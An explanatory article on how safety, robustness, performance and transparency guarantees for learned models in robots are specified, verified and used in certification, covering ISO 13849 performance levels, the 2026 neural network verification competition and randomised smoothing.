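# Guarantees of safety, robustness, performance and transparency for AI in robots, and their use in certification

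## What a guarantee is and what certifying a robot involves

In robotics, a guarantee is a statement that a named property of a robot, or of one of its parts, holds under stated conditions and assumptions, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Certification is the process by which an institution confirms that a product meets set requirements. Engineers have long had both for machines with hand-written control programs. Robots increasingly rely on learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. Such a model consists mostly of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it will work correctly in a new situation.

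The problem grew as robots moved beyond factories designed around them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes how engineers design the classical industrial robot and its factory together so that unexpected events are rare, and people step in when they occur. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and humanoids work in surroundings that aren't controlled this way, often near people, and meet situations that no designer listed in advance.

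### From camera image to motor command

A robot's software turns sensor readings into motion many times a second. Gammelli and colleagues call the stages See, Think and Act. Sensing programs turn raw signals from cameras, laser scanners and motors into local facts, such as an edge, a box or a person at the left of the picture. The robot then combines those facts over time into an estimate of where it and everything else are, which it uses to decide what to do next. Acting means working out a path that the robot's body can follow, then continuously correcting the motors as wheels slip and loads shift.

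In a real robot, each of these components runs at its own rate and uses the latest output from the others. In the textbook's example of a drone, the object detector processes about 30 images a second, the 3D map updates twice a second, the planner produces ten paths a second and the flight controller corrects the course 200 times a second. When the planner uses a map that is half a second old, a person walking through the scene has already moved well over half a metre. The robot can therefore react too late even if every component works correctly.

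Engineers can build such a system from separate modules that pass each other meaningful quantities, such as "person, 3.2 metres ahead, moving left". Or they can train an end-to-end policy, a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs actions. The most prominent kind of end-to-end policy today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which also takes a spoken or written instruction. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term only for models that generate the actions themselves, excluding systems in which a language model only chooses from a set of ready-made skills.

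Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain how OpenVLA, an open-source model for robot arms, turns a camera picture and an instruction into an action. Two image encoders convert the picture into vectors, which a language model with seven billion parameters processes together with the instruction. The language model then generates the action as a series of tokens, just as it would generate text. Each action has seven components, which cover the position and orientation of the hand and the state of the gripper. The designers divided the range of each component into 256 steps, and the model produces one token per component. No part of this process has to contain an explicit representation of where the cup is.

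Many robots fall between the two designs. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on camera-guided control, describes controllers that learn some of their behaviour from data but keep an explicit model of the robot's motion, with hard constraints. Gammelli and colleagues observe that classical algorithms also tend to reappear as safety layers or fallbacks around a learned policy.

The robot's design matters for guarantees mainly because it determines the interfaces between components. A modular robot's software contains an explicit estimate of each person's position, so an engineer can test, and perhaps prove, that "the detector places every person within 20 centimetres of the true position". An end-to-end policy exposes only the input image and the output motor command, so a claim about it has to cover all the processing in between at once. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026),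 a survey of the field, points out that components that each pass verification can still make an untrustworthy robot if their assumptions don't fit together.

### Doing the task, and four further properties

One example is a warehouse robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second along aisles where people also walk. It detects people with a camera and a neural network, and it must not hit them.

The robot is functional if it brings the goods where they belong, and a demonstration video usually shows about that much. A functional robot can still fail on safety, robustness, performance or transparency.

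Safety concerns harm. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, take their definition from the US standards institute NIST: under defined conditions, a safe system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. For mobile robots they narrow this to limiting the chance of a collision. A safety failure need not look like a failure at all. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers its load on time and on the way passes a crouching worker at full speed with a hand's breadth to spare. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has the term "unsafe success" for this, and proposes to count it by a safe-success rate:

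safe-success rate = (trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation) / (all trials)

If a robot completes 98 of 100 deliveries but comes too close to someone in five of those, its ordinary success rate is 98% and its safe-success rate 93%. The survey also lists the opposite case, safe failure, in which the robot abandons the task but harms nobody. A robot that stops for every shadow scores well on safety and is useless. (Stopping isn't always safe either. It usually is for a machine on wheels; a humanoid that cuts its motors in mid-stride falls over.)

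Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbed inputs. The network may detect people reliably under the lamps of the hall where the developers recorded the training images, but miss a worker standing in front of an open loading door with low sun behind. Dirt on the lens, motion blur, slow calibration drift, partly hidden bodies or an attacker's printed pattern can have the same effect. The survey recommends judging robustness by the effects on the task and on safety, not by classification accuracy alone. That seems right for the warehouse, because a detector that misses a person in one image out of thirty probably does no damage, while one that misses the same person in thirty consecutive images may.

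Performance means a stated success rate under stated conditions. Hochedel and Lalonde fine-tuned OpenVLA and a faster successor on demonstrations they had collected with a UR5e, a common industrial arm. The offline indicators looked promising, but the behaviour was unstable on the physical arm, where each action changes the next image. They trace this to a mix of mismatched coordinate frames, images and actions slightly out of step, differences in how the software prepared images for training and for use, and gaps in the data. They conclude that deployment depends less on a more capable model than on control of the whole pipeline. A success rate therefore applies to a complete set-up, and a figure for the model alone is weak evidence of how the robot will perform.

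Transparency means that people can inspect the robot's decisions. Suppose the warehouse robot clips a worker. If it is built from modules and keeps a log, an investigator can look up whether the detector missed the person or the planner ignored a correct detection. With an end-to-end policy, that question may have no clear answer because, as Hochedel and Lalonde note, the internal decision process is less transparent than in a modular system. The developers can retrain the model, but they would have trouble showing that they removed the cause. Transparency also matters legally. Strawn and Sokol point out that an autonomous vehicle contains sensors and systems from several manufacturers, so it is hard to hold anyone to account without an explanation of the decision.

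### The parts of a guarantee

"The robot is safe" is not yet a guarantee, because nobody could say what would refute it. A usable guarantee names a property, the set of conditions in which the property holds, the strength of the claim, and the assumptions behind it. In symbols, with assumptions A, a set of situations C and a property φ, the strongest form is

if A holds, then φ(x) is true for every x in C,

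and the probabilistic form is

if A holds, then φ(x) is true with probability at least 1 − δ for an x drawn at random from the situations in use,

where δ is the tolerated chance of error.

For the warehouse robot, φ might be "the network reports the person in the picture". C might be all situations with an upright person, at most half hidden, between one and six metres away, in an aisle of at least a given brightness. The assumptions might include that the camera is in the position where the technicians calibrated it.

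Conditions and assumptions are easy to confuse, but they fail differently. If the lights go out, the robot is outside C and the guarantee doesn't apply; a light sensor can detect this and stop the robot. If someone has knocked the camera out of position, the guarantee may be false even though the lights are on, the person is upright and everything appears to be inside C. A list of assumptions is therefore more useful when it comes with a way to check each one while the robot is operating.

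The strength of a guarantee depends on the evidence behind it. A proof covers every member of C, including those nobody thought of, but it concerns a mathematical model of the robot, so any mismatch between the model and the machine can make it wrong in practice. A statistical claim needs no such model, but it holds only if the sampled situations resemble those in use. A test result such as "no misses in 500 trials" is certain only for those 500, and drawing a conclusion about the next trial requires statistical inference. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds records from actual operation, which are the most realistic evidence but are easy to overrate, because a year without an accident can reflect careful use, few encounters with people, or luck. The survey advises against merging these kinds of evidence into a single score and recommends combining them through explicit claims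 and assumptions.

A probability also needs a unit. If a detector is "99.9% reliable" per image, it misses a visible person in one image out of a thousand. With a camera that delivers 30 images a second, it will miss somebody about every half minute while people are in view. The same percentage per encounter, or per working day, is a very different claim. Machine-learning papers tend to report errors per image or per trial, while safety engineers count them per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how errors cluster in time.

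### Trusted AI and the CERTAIN centre

Research centred on guarantees of this sort is called "trusted AI". One of the main centres for it is CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, which the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) launched in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2023. DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023), the press release for the launch, gives the aim as technologies that provide "functional and other guarantees", so that AI systems do exactly what their designers intended, and mentions a demand for certificates or seals of quality. Philipp Slusallek, one of the founders, said in the release that we can meaningfully discuss the ethics of AI only on the basis of guarantees.

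The definitions on the centre's pages vary in scope. DFKI's *ToCertain*, the page of the project funding the centre's build-up, defines trusted AI as trustworthy AI that offers guarantees about its functionality. CERTAIN's *Who we are* promises guarantees and certifications only "in specific use-cases" and quotes a member of the centre's advisory board on formal and empirical guarantees that extend to fairness, transparency and robustness. In a leaflet, CERTAIN asks for guarantees to be an integral part of system design rather than a purely technical test.

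DFKI's *CERTAIN*, a later overview, lists four strategies: guarantees by design, by tools, by insight and by interaction. Guarantee by design means building verifiable properties into a system from the outset, which can lead to a proof. The tools are systematic tests, which produce a test result or, with suitable sampling, a probability. Insight means simulation and visualisation, and interaction means human feedback during development. Both can improve a system and help people understand it, but neither alone establishes that a named property holds. The programme therefore uses "guarantee" more loosely than a mathematician would, so a claim that a system comes with guarantees is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

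Robots are only part of the centre's work. CERTAIN's *What we do* lists safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) alongside the interpretability of language models, guardrails for large models and AI ethics. DFKI's clearest robotics case is a separate project, VeryHuman, on walking humanoids. According to a report on the science news service idw, the researchers wrote mathematical specifications into the training, so that the learning system earned reward for results they could verify. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* presents this as mathematical proof that a robot will behave safely and stably "in any situation". The same page explains that the method works on an abstract model of walking. The proof may well be valuable, but it covers only the situations in that model, and only if real legs and floors behave like the modelled ones.

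### Mathematical certificates and institutional certification

CERTAIN's stated purpose is to provide "guarantees for and certification of AI systems". Guarantees and certification involve two unrelated meanings of the word "certificate". In mathematics, a certificate is an object that establishes a claim and that anyone can check. For example, the factors 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because their product is 8,633. For a robot, the certificate may be a computed bound on a network's output over a whole set of images, or a function of position and speed that defines a boundary between safe and dangerous states that the controlled robot can't cross.

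The other kind is a document from an institution. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a white paper on certifying machine-learning applications, lists certificates, standards, norms and accreditations among the tools a society uses to formally express its reliance on a technology. People issue such a document after reading files, watching tests and judging a specific version of a product. A robot with a flawless mathematical certificate for its braking controller can rightly fail certification, for instance because nobody considered what happens when the battery runs low. Most certified machines on the market were certified without a mathematical proof.

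The manufacturer does most of the work in certification. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway, sets out the steps under European machinery law. The manufacturer first defines the machine's limits: its users and their training, its foreseeable misuse, its reach, its lifetime, and the temperatures and dust levels in which it works. Within those limits, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk of each, and reduces the risks. Design changes take priority over protective devices, which take priority over warnings in the manual. Finally, a responsible person signs a declaration of conformity, and the machine gets its CE mark. A warehouse operator who later modifies the robot, or joins several machines into one installation, can take on the manufacturer's duties.

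The operating domain of a robot with learned models consists of the places, conditions and tasks for which the manufacturer designs the robot and makes claims about it. It resembles Lundteigen's machine limits, and the term comes from "operational design domain" in autonomous driving. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a label like "indoor operation" is too broad to be useful. The survey calls for specifying the robot's exact configuration, its tools and loads, the kinds of objects, the workspace, how close people may come, the state of communication and the degree of supervision. For the warehouse robot, the manufacturer would have to specify whether people may crouch, carry large boxes or wear reflective clothing, because a network trained on few such images may handle them badly. The operating domain plays the same role for the whole robot as the set C does for a single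 guarantee.

Standards bodies write down what counts as good practice. The international organisations ISO and IEC draft most of the relevant texts, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopt them, and the European Commission publishes a list of those it recognises as "harmonised". According to the handbook on machine controls from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the machine meets the corresponding requirements.

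An outside assessor checks the manufacturer's work. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, says it analyses the documents and tests the safety functions, both in normal operation and with deliberately introduced faults. For many machines, manufacturers can legally choose whether to have an outside assessment, but from January 2027 the new EU Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The assessor judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Some manufacturers present the claim and the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated use is safe.

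### Functional safety and performance levels

Much of what assessors examine falls under functional safety, the discipline that keeps dangerous failures of safety functions below a set rate. DGUV limits it to dangers that arise when a control system malfunctions. In the warehouse robot, that includes a brake command that never arrives but not a sharp edge.

The unit of analysis is the whole safety function. For example, "stop when a person is in the path" includes the camera that takes the picture, the computer that evaluates it and the brake that stops the robot. If any of them fails dangerously, the function is lost. ISO 13849, the most widely used standard for machine controls, grades such functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, and ties each grade to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen tabulates these ranges with the safety integrity levels (SIL)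 of a parallel standard, IEC 62061. The third column here gives the inverse of that rate.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | SIL 2 |
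| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | SIL 3 |

PL d thus means that the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock accumulates 8.76 million hours a year. At PL d, the fleet's operator should expect between about one and nine dangerous failures of the stop function each year. A failure causes harm only if somebody is in the robot's way before anyone notices it.

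The manufacturer derives the required level from the risk assessment. Severe injuries, frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding the hazard all raise it. ISO 13849 offers five standard architectures for reaching that level, from a single channel to redundant ones. For each channel, the engineers calculate the mean time to a dangerous failure and the share of failures that built-in diagnostics catch. They also have to allow for common causes, which are events that disable both channels together.

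This works well for relays, valves and brakes, because they wear out and their makers can state how many switching cycles pass before a tenth of them fail. Software doesn't wear out, so functional safety treats an error in it as a systematic fault and counters it mainly with rules for specification and development. These rules depend on somebody being able to write down what the program should do and check the code against it. No such specification exists for a task like "find the person in this picture".

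A neural network fails on certain inputs every time it receives them. The number of dangerous failures per hour therefore depends on both the network and how often its operating domain, the warehouse, produces those inputs, and it can change when the company paints a wall. Redundancy also helps less than it does with hardware, because two copies of the same network, given the same picture, miss the same person at the same moment. Anyone who wants to include the camera and its network in a PL d safety function must therefore either establish which inputs the network can err on or bound how often it errs.

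## Proving properties of neural networks

Formal verification means proving by computation that a system meets a written specification for every input in a given set. A manufacturer can use it to try to prove that a neural network makes no errors on that set. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, so one can calculate the range of outputs it can produce without understanding why its parameters have the values they do.

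### From a requirement to a search for violations

The engineer first translates the requirement into a precondition, which describes a set X of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes a set Y of acceptable outputs. For a network f, the claim to prove is

f(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers about the state of the aircraft and outputs five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A rule such as "if another aircraft is close on the left, don't advise a left turn" becomes a range for each of the five inputs, plus the condition that the score for a left turn isn't the lowest.

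Specifications are harder to write for camera images, because the inputs are thousands of brightness values that mean little individually. The usual specification is local robustness. The engineer picks one image x₀ and a small number ε. The precondition admits every image in which no pixel differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε, and the postcondition requires the network to give the same answer for all of them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in this property to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the output of even the most accurate networks.

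A verifier then looks for a violation, an x in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false and the engineer has a concrete failure to study. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. Otherwise it runs out of time and returns "unknown". Looking only for violations is easier, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this "falsification" to distinguish it from verification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

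The network's nonlinear functions make verification difficult. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each ReLU neuron follows one of these two linear rules, depending on its input. If the rule at every neuron were fixed, verification would be a routine linear programming problem. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these never occur for any input in X, and the verifier has to determine which ones do.

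Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation can be checked quickly, and that a method fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve a whole family of notoriously hard problems. In one of the competition's benchmarks, each network encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, and a violation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles within the time limit. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular trained network will take.

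### Bounds and splits

Most successful verifiers use a technique called bound propagation. They send a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculate bounds on the possible outputs, rather than going through the combinations one at a time.

Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1,

and the task of proving that y is never negative. Write a for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(x − 0.5), so that y = a − b. The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does a. The input to b lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so b lies between 0 and 0.5. The smallest possible a minus the largest possible b is −0.5, and the largest a minus the smallest b is 1. The verifier concludes that y lies between −0.5 and 1, which is correct but doesn't prove the property.

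The true range of y is 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores that a and b depend on the same x. Its bound allows for the bad case where a = 0 and b = 0.5 together, which can't happen because a is 0 only at x = 0 and b is 0.5 only at x = 1. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 recovers enough of this information.

| Range of x | a | b | Bound on y = a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
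| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The lower bound is 0 on both halves, which together cover every x, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Verifiers automate this as branch and bound. They calculate bounds for a region and discard it if the bounds satisfy the postcondition. Otherwise, they split the region and repeat. They also test individual inputs to look for violations. (If the postcondition had been y ≥ 0.1, testing x = 0 would have disproved it immediately.) Splitting the input ranges works when there are few inputs, but halving the range of one pixel in an image barely changes the bounds, so verifiers split on neurons instead. They treat the case in which a neuron's input is negative separately from the case in which it is positive. In the example, the two kinds of split coincide because b switches at exactly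 x = 0.5. Most of the computing time is spent on the resulting cases, whose number can double with every further split.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed intervals. For an input between −0.5 and 0.5, the ReLU curve never rises above the line joining its two end points, which in the example gives b ≤ 0.5x. Since a = x on the whole range, y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative, so the property is proved without any split. For the line underneath the curve, any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Changing α from 0 to 1 lowers the upper bound on y from 1 to 0.5, which is exact. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes for the whole network on graphics processors, using gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. In networks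 with many layers, some slack remains at each layer and feeds into the next, so the bounds widen with depth.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In July 2026 thirteen tools took part, and the organisers ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. Participants voted to choose the regular track's 24 benchmarks, which contained 3,373 instances in total.

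Nobody knows the correct answer to most instances in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers check the reported violation, and if it is genuine, the tools that claimed to have proved the property lose points. If every tool makes the same mistake, it goes unnoticed.

| Rank | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proved | Violations found | Share solved | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
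| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 benchmarks in the regular track and NeuralSAT came second. This time NeuralSAT's 94 penalties wiped out its score on two benchmarks. The newcomer in second place, Vibecheck, is a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write over two months. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that tries an attack, then calculates linear bounds, and never splits.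 It solved nearly half of the instances, so a good part of the competition is fairly easy.

The winner's 93.8% therefore needs careful interpretation. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the two leading tools solved all of them. On a benchmark of image classifiers that are hard to verify, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3%. On traffic-sign classifiers, two of which recognise more than 95% of German test signs, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness in any.

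### Benchmark networks and robot policies

The benchmarks closest to robot vision are much smaller than what robots now use, or cover very small changes.

| Benchmark | Network | Changes covered | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |
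| YOLO object detector | simplified version, 52 × 52 pixels | bounded pixel changes | 66 of 72 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | camera shifts of about 0.01 mm, or turns of 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 |

A change of 1/255 is a single step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The MetaRoom specifications are more relevant to a robot because they describe camera movement, but a warehouse robot driving at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.01 millimetres in about seven millionths of a second. The VGG16 result is impressive given the size of the network, but it consists of 18 instances that concern only changes to individual pixels.

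The seven-billion-parameter language model in OpenVLA is about 50 times the size of VGG16 and more than 90,000 times the size of the largest of the vision transformers, which share its basic architecture. The team that proposed the benchmark had already simplified these transformers to make verification manageable, cutting the number of layers and replacing a standard component.

Training a network so that its bounds stay tight can make it easier to verify, but reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classifies 57% of the test images correctly, and for 35% the answer is both correct and provably stable under changes of up to 8/255. Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

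A network's size also makes it hard to connect proofs about it with proofs about the rest of the robot. Daggitt (2026) notes in lecture slides that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant, which is software for developing machine-checked proofs, may crash the software. The main ways around the size limit are randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical bound on robustness for much larger networks, and verifying only a small safety module that runs alongside a large policy.

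### A generative network in place of the camera

Pixel changes are also a poor description of what a moving camera records. When a taxiing aircraft drifts two metres off the centre line, nearly every pixel changes, and a controller that steers by the image should correct the drift. No formula describes the set of all images the camera could take from that position.

A benchmark on aircraft taxiing avoids this problem by placing a generative network, trained to produce camera images, in front of the controller network. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover whole ranges of positions and headings. The specification requires the output to stay within a band around a simple linear formula, which engineers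 can use in place of the network when they analyse how the aircraft moves. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, and the property holds in 59 of them and fails in one.

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. It doesn't apply if the real camera delivers something else, such as an image with rain on the lens, worn paint or the shadow of a fuel truck, and two numbers can't capture much of that variety. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that, for every real view in the operating domain, the generator can produce an image close enough for the controller to react in the same way. A verifier can't prove this assumption, because the formula doesn't include the real taxiway. Evidence for it has to come from comparing generated images with recorded ones, and that evidence is statistical.

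This trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the taxiing proof covers a useful range of situations under an assumption that engineers can at least test. A proof about changes of 1/255 needs hardly any assumptions about the world, but it covers almost nothing that happens to a camera.

Both kinds of proof cover a single pass through the network. Sasaki et al. report on a companion competition, ARCH-COMP, for closed-loop behaviour, where the network's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input.

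### Who specifies that a person is present

For the warehouse robot, the requirement is that the network reports a person whenever one is in the picture. The postcondition is easy to write, but the precondition would have to define which arrays of pixels show a person. Nobody can write that definition, which is why the robot needs a network to find people.

Local robustness avoids the need for the definition because a human labels one photograph and the proof extends that label to almost identical images. In the YOLO benchmark, for example, at least one of the detector's boxes must keep identifying the same object with enough confidence under every permitted change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 instances. But these proofs don't extend to the next worker who walks into the aisle. Generalising from proofs on sampled photographs to all the photographs a robot will take is a statistical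 claim. A stable answer can also be wrong, and the vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

More expressive languages don't remove the problem. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, in which engineers can write requirements on behaviour over time. With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the robot's speed, a stopping rule could be

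□ (d < 2 m ⇒ ◇[0, 0.5 s] v = 0),

which means that at all times, if somebody is closer than two metres, the robot reaches a standstill within half a second. The formula is exact about timing and speed. However, d is the true distance. A simulator knows it, but the real robot has only the detector's estimate, whose reliability was the question to begin with. The formula is a usable specification for the planner and the brakes, and it leaves the link between pixels and people to other methods.

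Specifications are thus most convincing where the inputs already have a meaning, as in ACAS Xu, which favours modular robots over end-to-end policies.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers use real-number arithmetic, while a robot's computer rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because single precision cannot represent 16,777,217 (2²⁴ + 1). The order of the additions can also change the result. The paper argues that a verifier should be correct for the network as it runs on the deployed machine, rather than for the ideal, full-precision network.

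The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into the same difficulty. In earlier years they accepted violations that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation of it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the input of a reported violation had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output in one fixed software environment. Under what Ladner and colleagues call a compromise, a tool kept its points if the output met the condition for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the result no longer counted against tools that had proved the property.

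PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. A more thorough option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) supplies 912 test programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. A manufacturer can also require a safety margin well above the possible rounding error. It should repeat the proof for the exact version on the robot, because compressing a network's weights to fit a small chip produces a different function.

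Verifiers can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at them, but this benchmark can't confirm this because its designers removed the instances for which they could find a violation. A faulty tool that always answered "holds" would also score very well. ACT gave ten wrong or invalid answers elsewhere. Another benchmark contains violations that its designers hid from the standard attacks, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

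The more reliable remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small independent program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou. It relies on Farkas' lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The weights are a mathematical certificate that no solution exists. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs from all tools in the competition as a longer-term goal.

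### The code around the network

Formal verification has a longer record with the conventional software around the network, which reads the camera, decodes images, plans paths and commands the brakes. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list dozens of projects, on pilotless aircraft and surgical robots among others. Such work used to take experts years, but AI has made it much less work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-undetected bugs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for 239 test programs,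 on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof for a complete program on the more widespread x86 processors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to modelling and specification. Robot makers could use such proofs to rule out whole classes of faults in an image decoder or a brake controller, because people can write down what that code should do. The proofs would not show that the network finds the person in a correctly decoded image.

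## Robustness to disturbed and manipulated inputs

A network that finds a person in a clear image can miss the same person in a disturbed version of that image. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence of robustness to one type of change doesn't establish robustness to another. For robots, it helps to distinguish three threats.

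Natural disturbances such as poor light, blur, image noise or a slightly shifted camera change the camera image but not the task or the right action. A change of scene or wording, such as a cup standing elsewhere or an order phrased differently, puts the robot in a different situation. The right action may then change too, so a robot that carries on as before can be making a mistake. In a deliberate attack, somebody looks for an input on which the model fails, either by altering the image data or by placing a patch or a patterned object in view of the camera. Average success rates are a reasonable measure of robustness to natural disturbances but a poor one for attacks, because the attacker is looking for the worst case.

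### Randomised smoothing

The proofs of local robustness in the previous section rely on bound propagation, which becomes too loose or too slow for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the most scalable way to certify robustness.

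The computer makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The network classifies all the copies, and the most frequent answer wins. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If p is above one half, no change to the original image with a length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

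can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If an attacker shifts the image by a length d, the probability of the winning answer cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), whatever the network does. This bound stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R.

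If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and how much each value can change within this radius depends on how many of them change.

| What changes | Number of values | Permitted change per value, in grey levels (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value | 1 | 148 |
| A patch of 38 × 38 pixels | 4,332 | 2.3 |
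| The whole image | 150,528 | 0.4 |

Brightening the whole picture by one grey level is a change of length 1.52, which is already outside the radius. A printed patch is far outside it too, because it changes the pixels it covers by much more than two grey levels.

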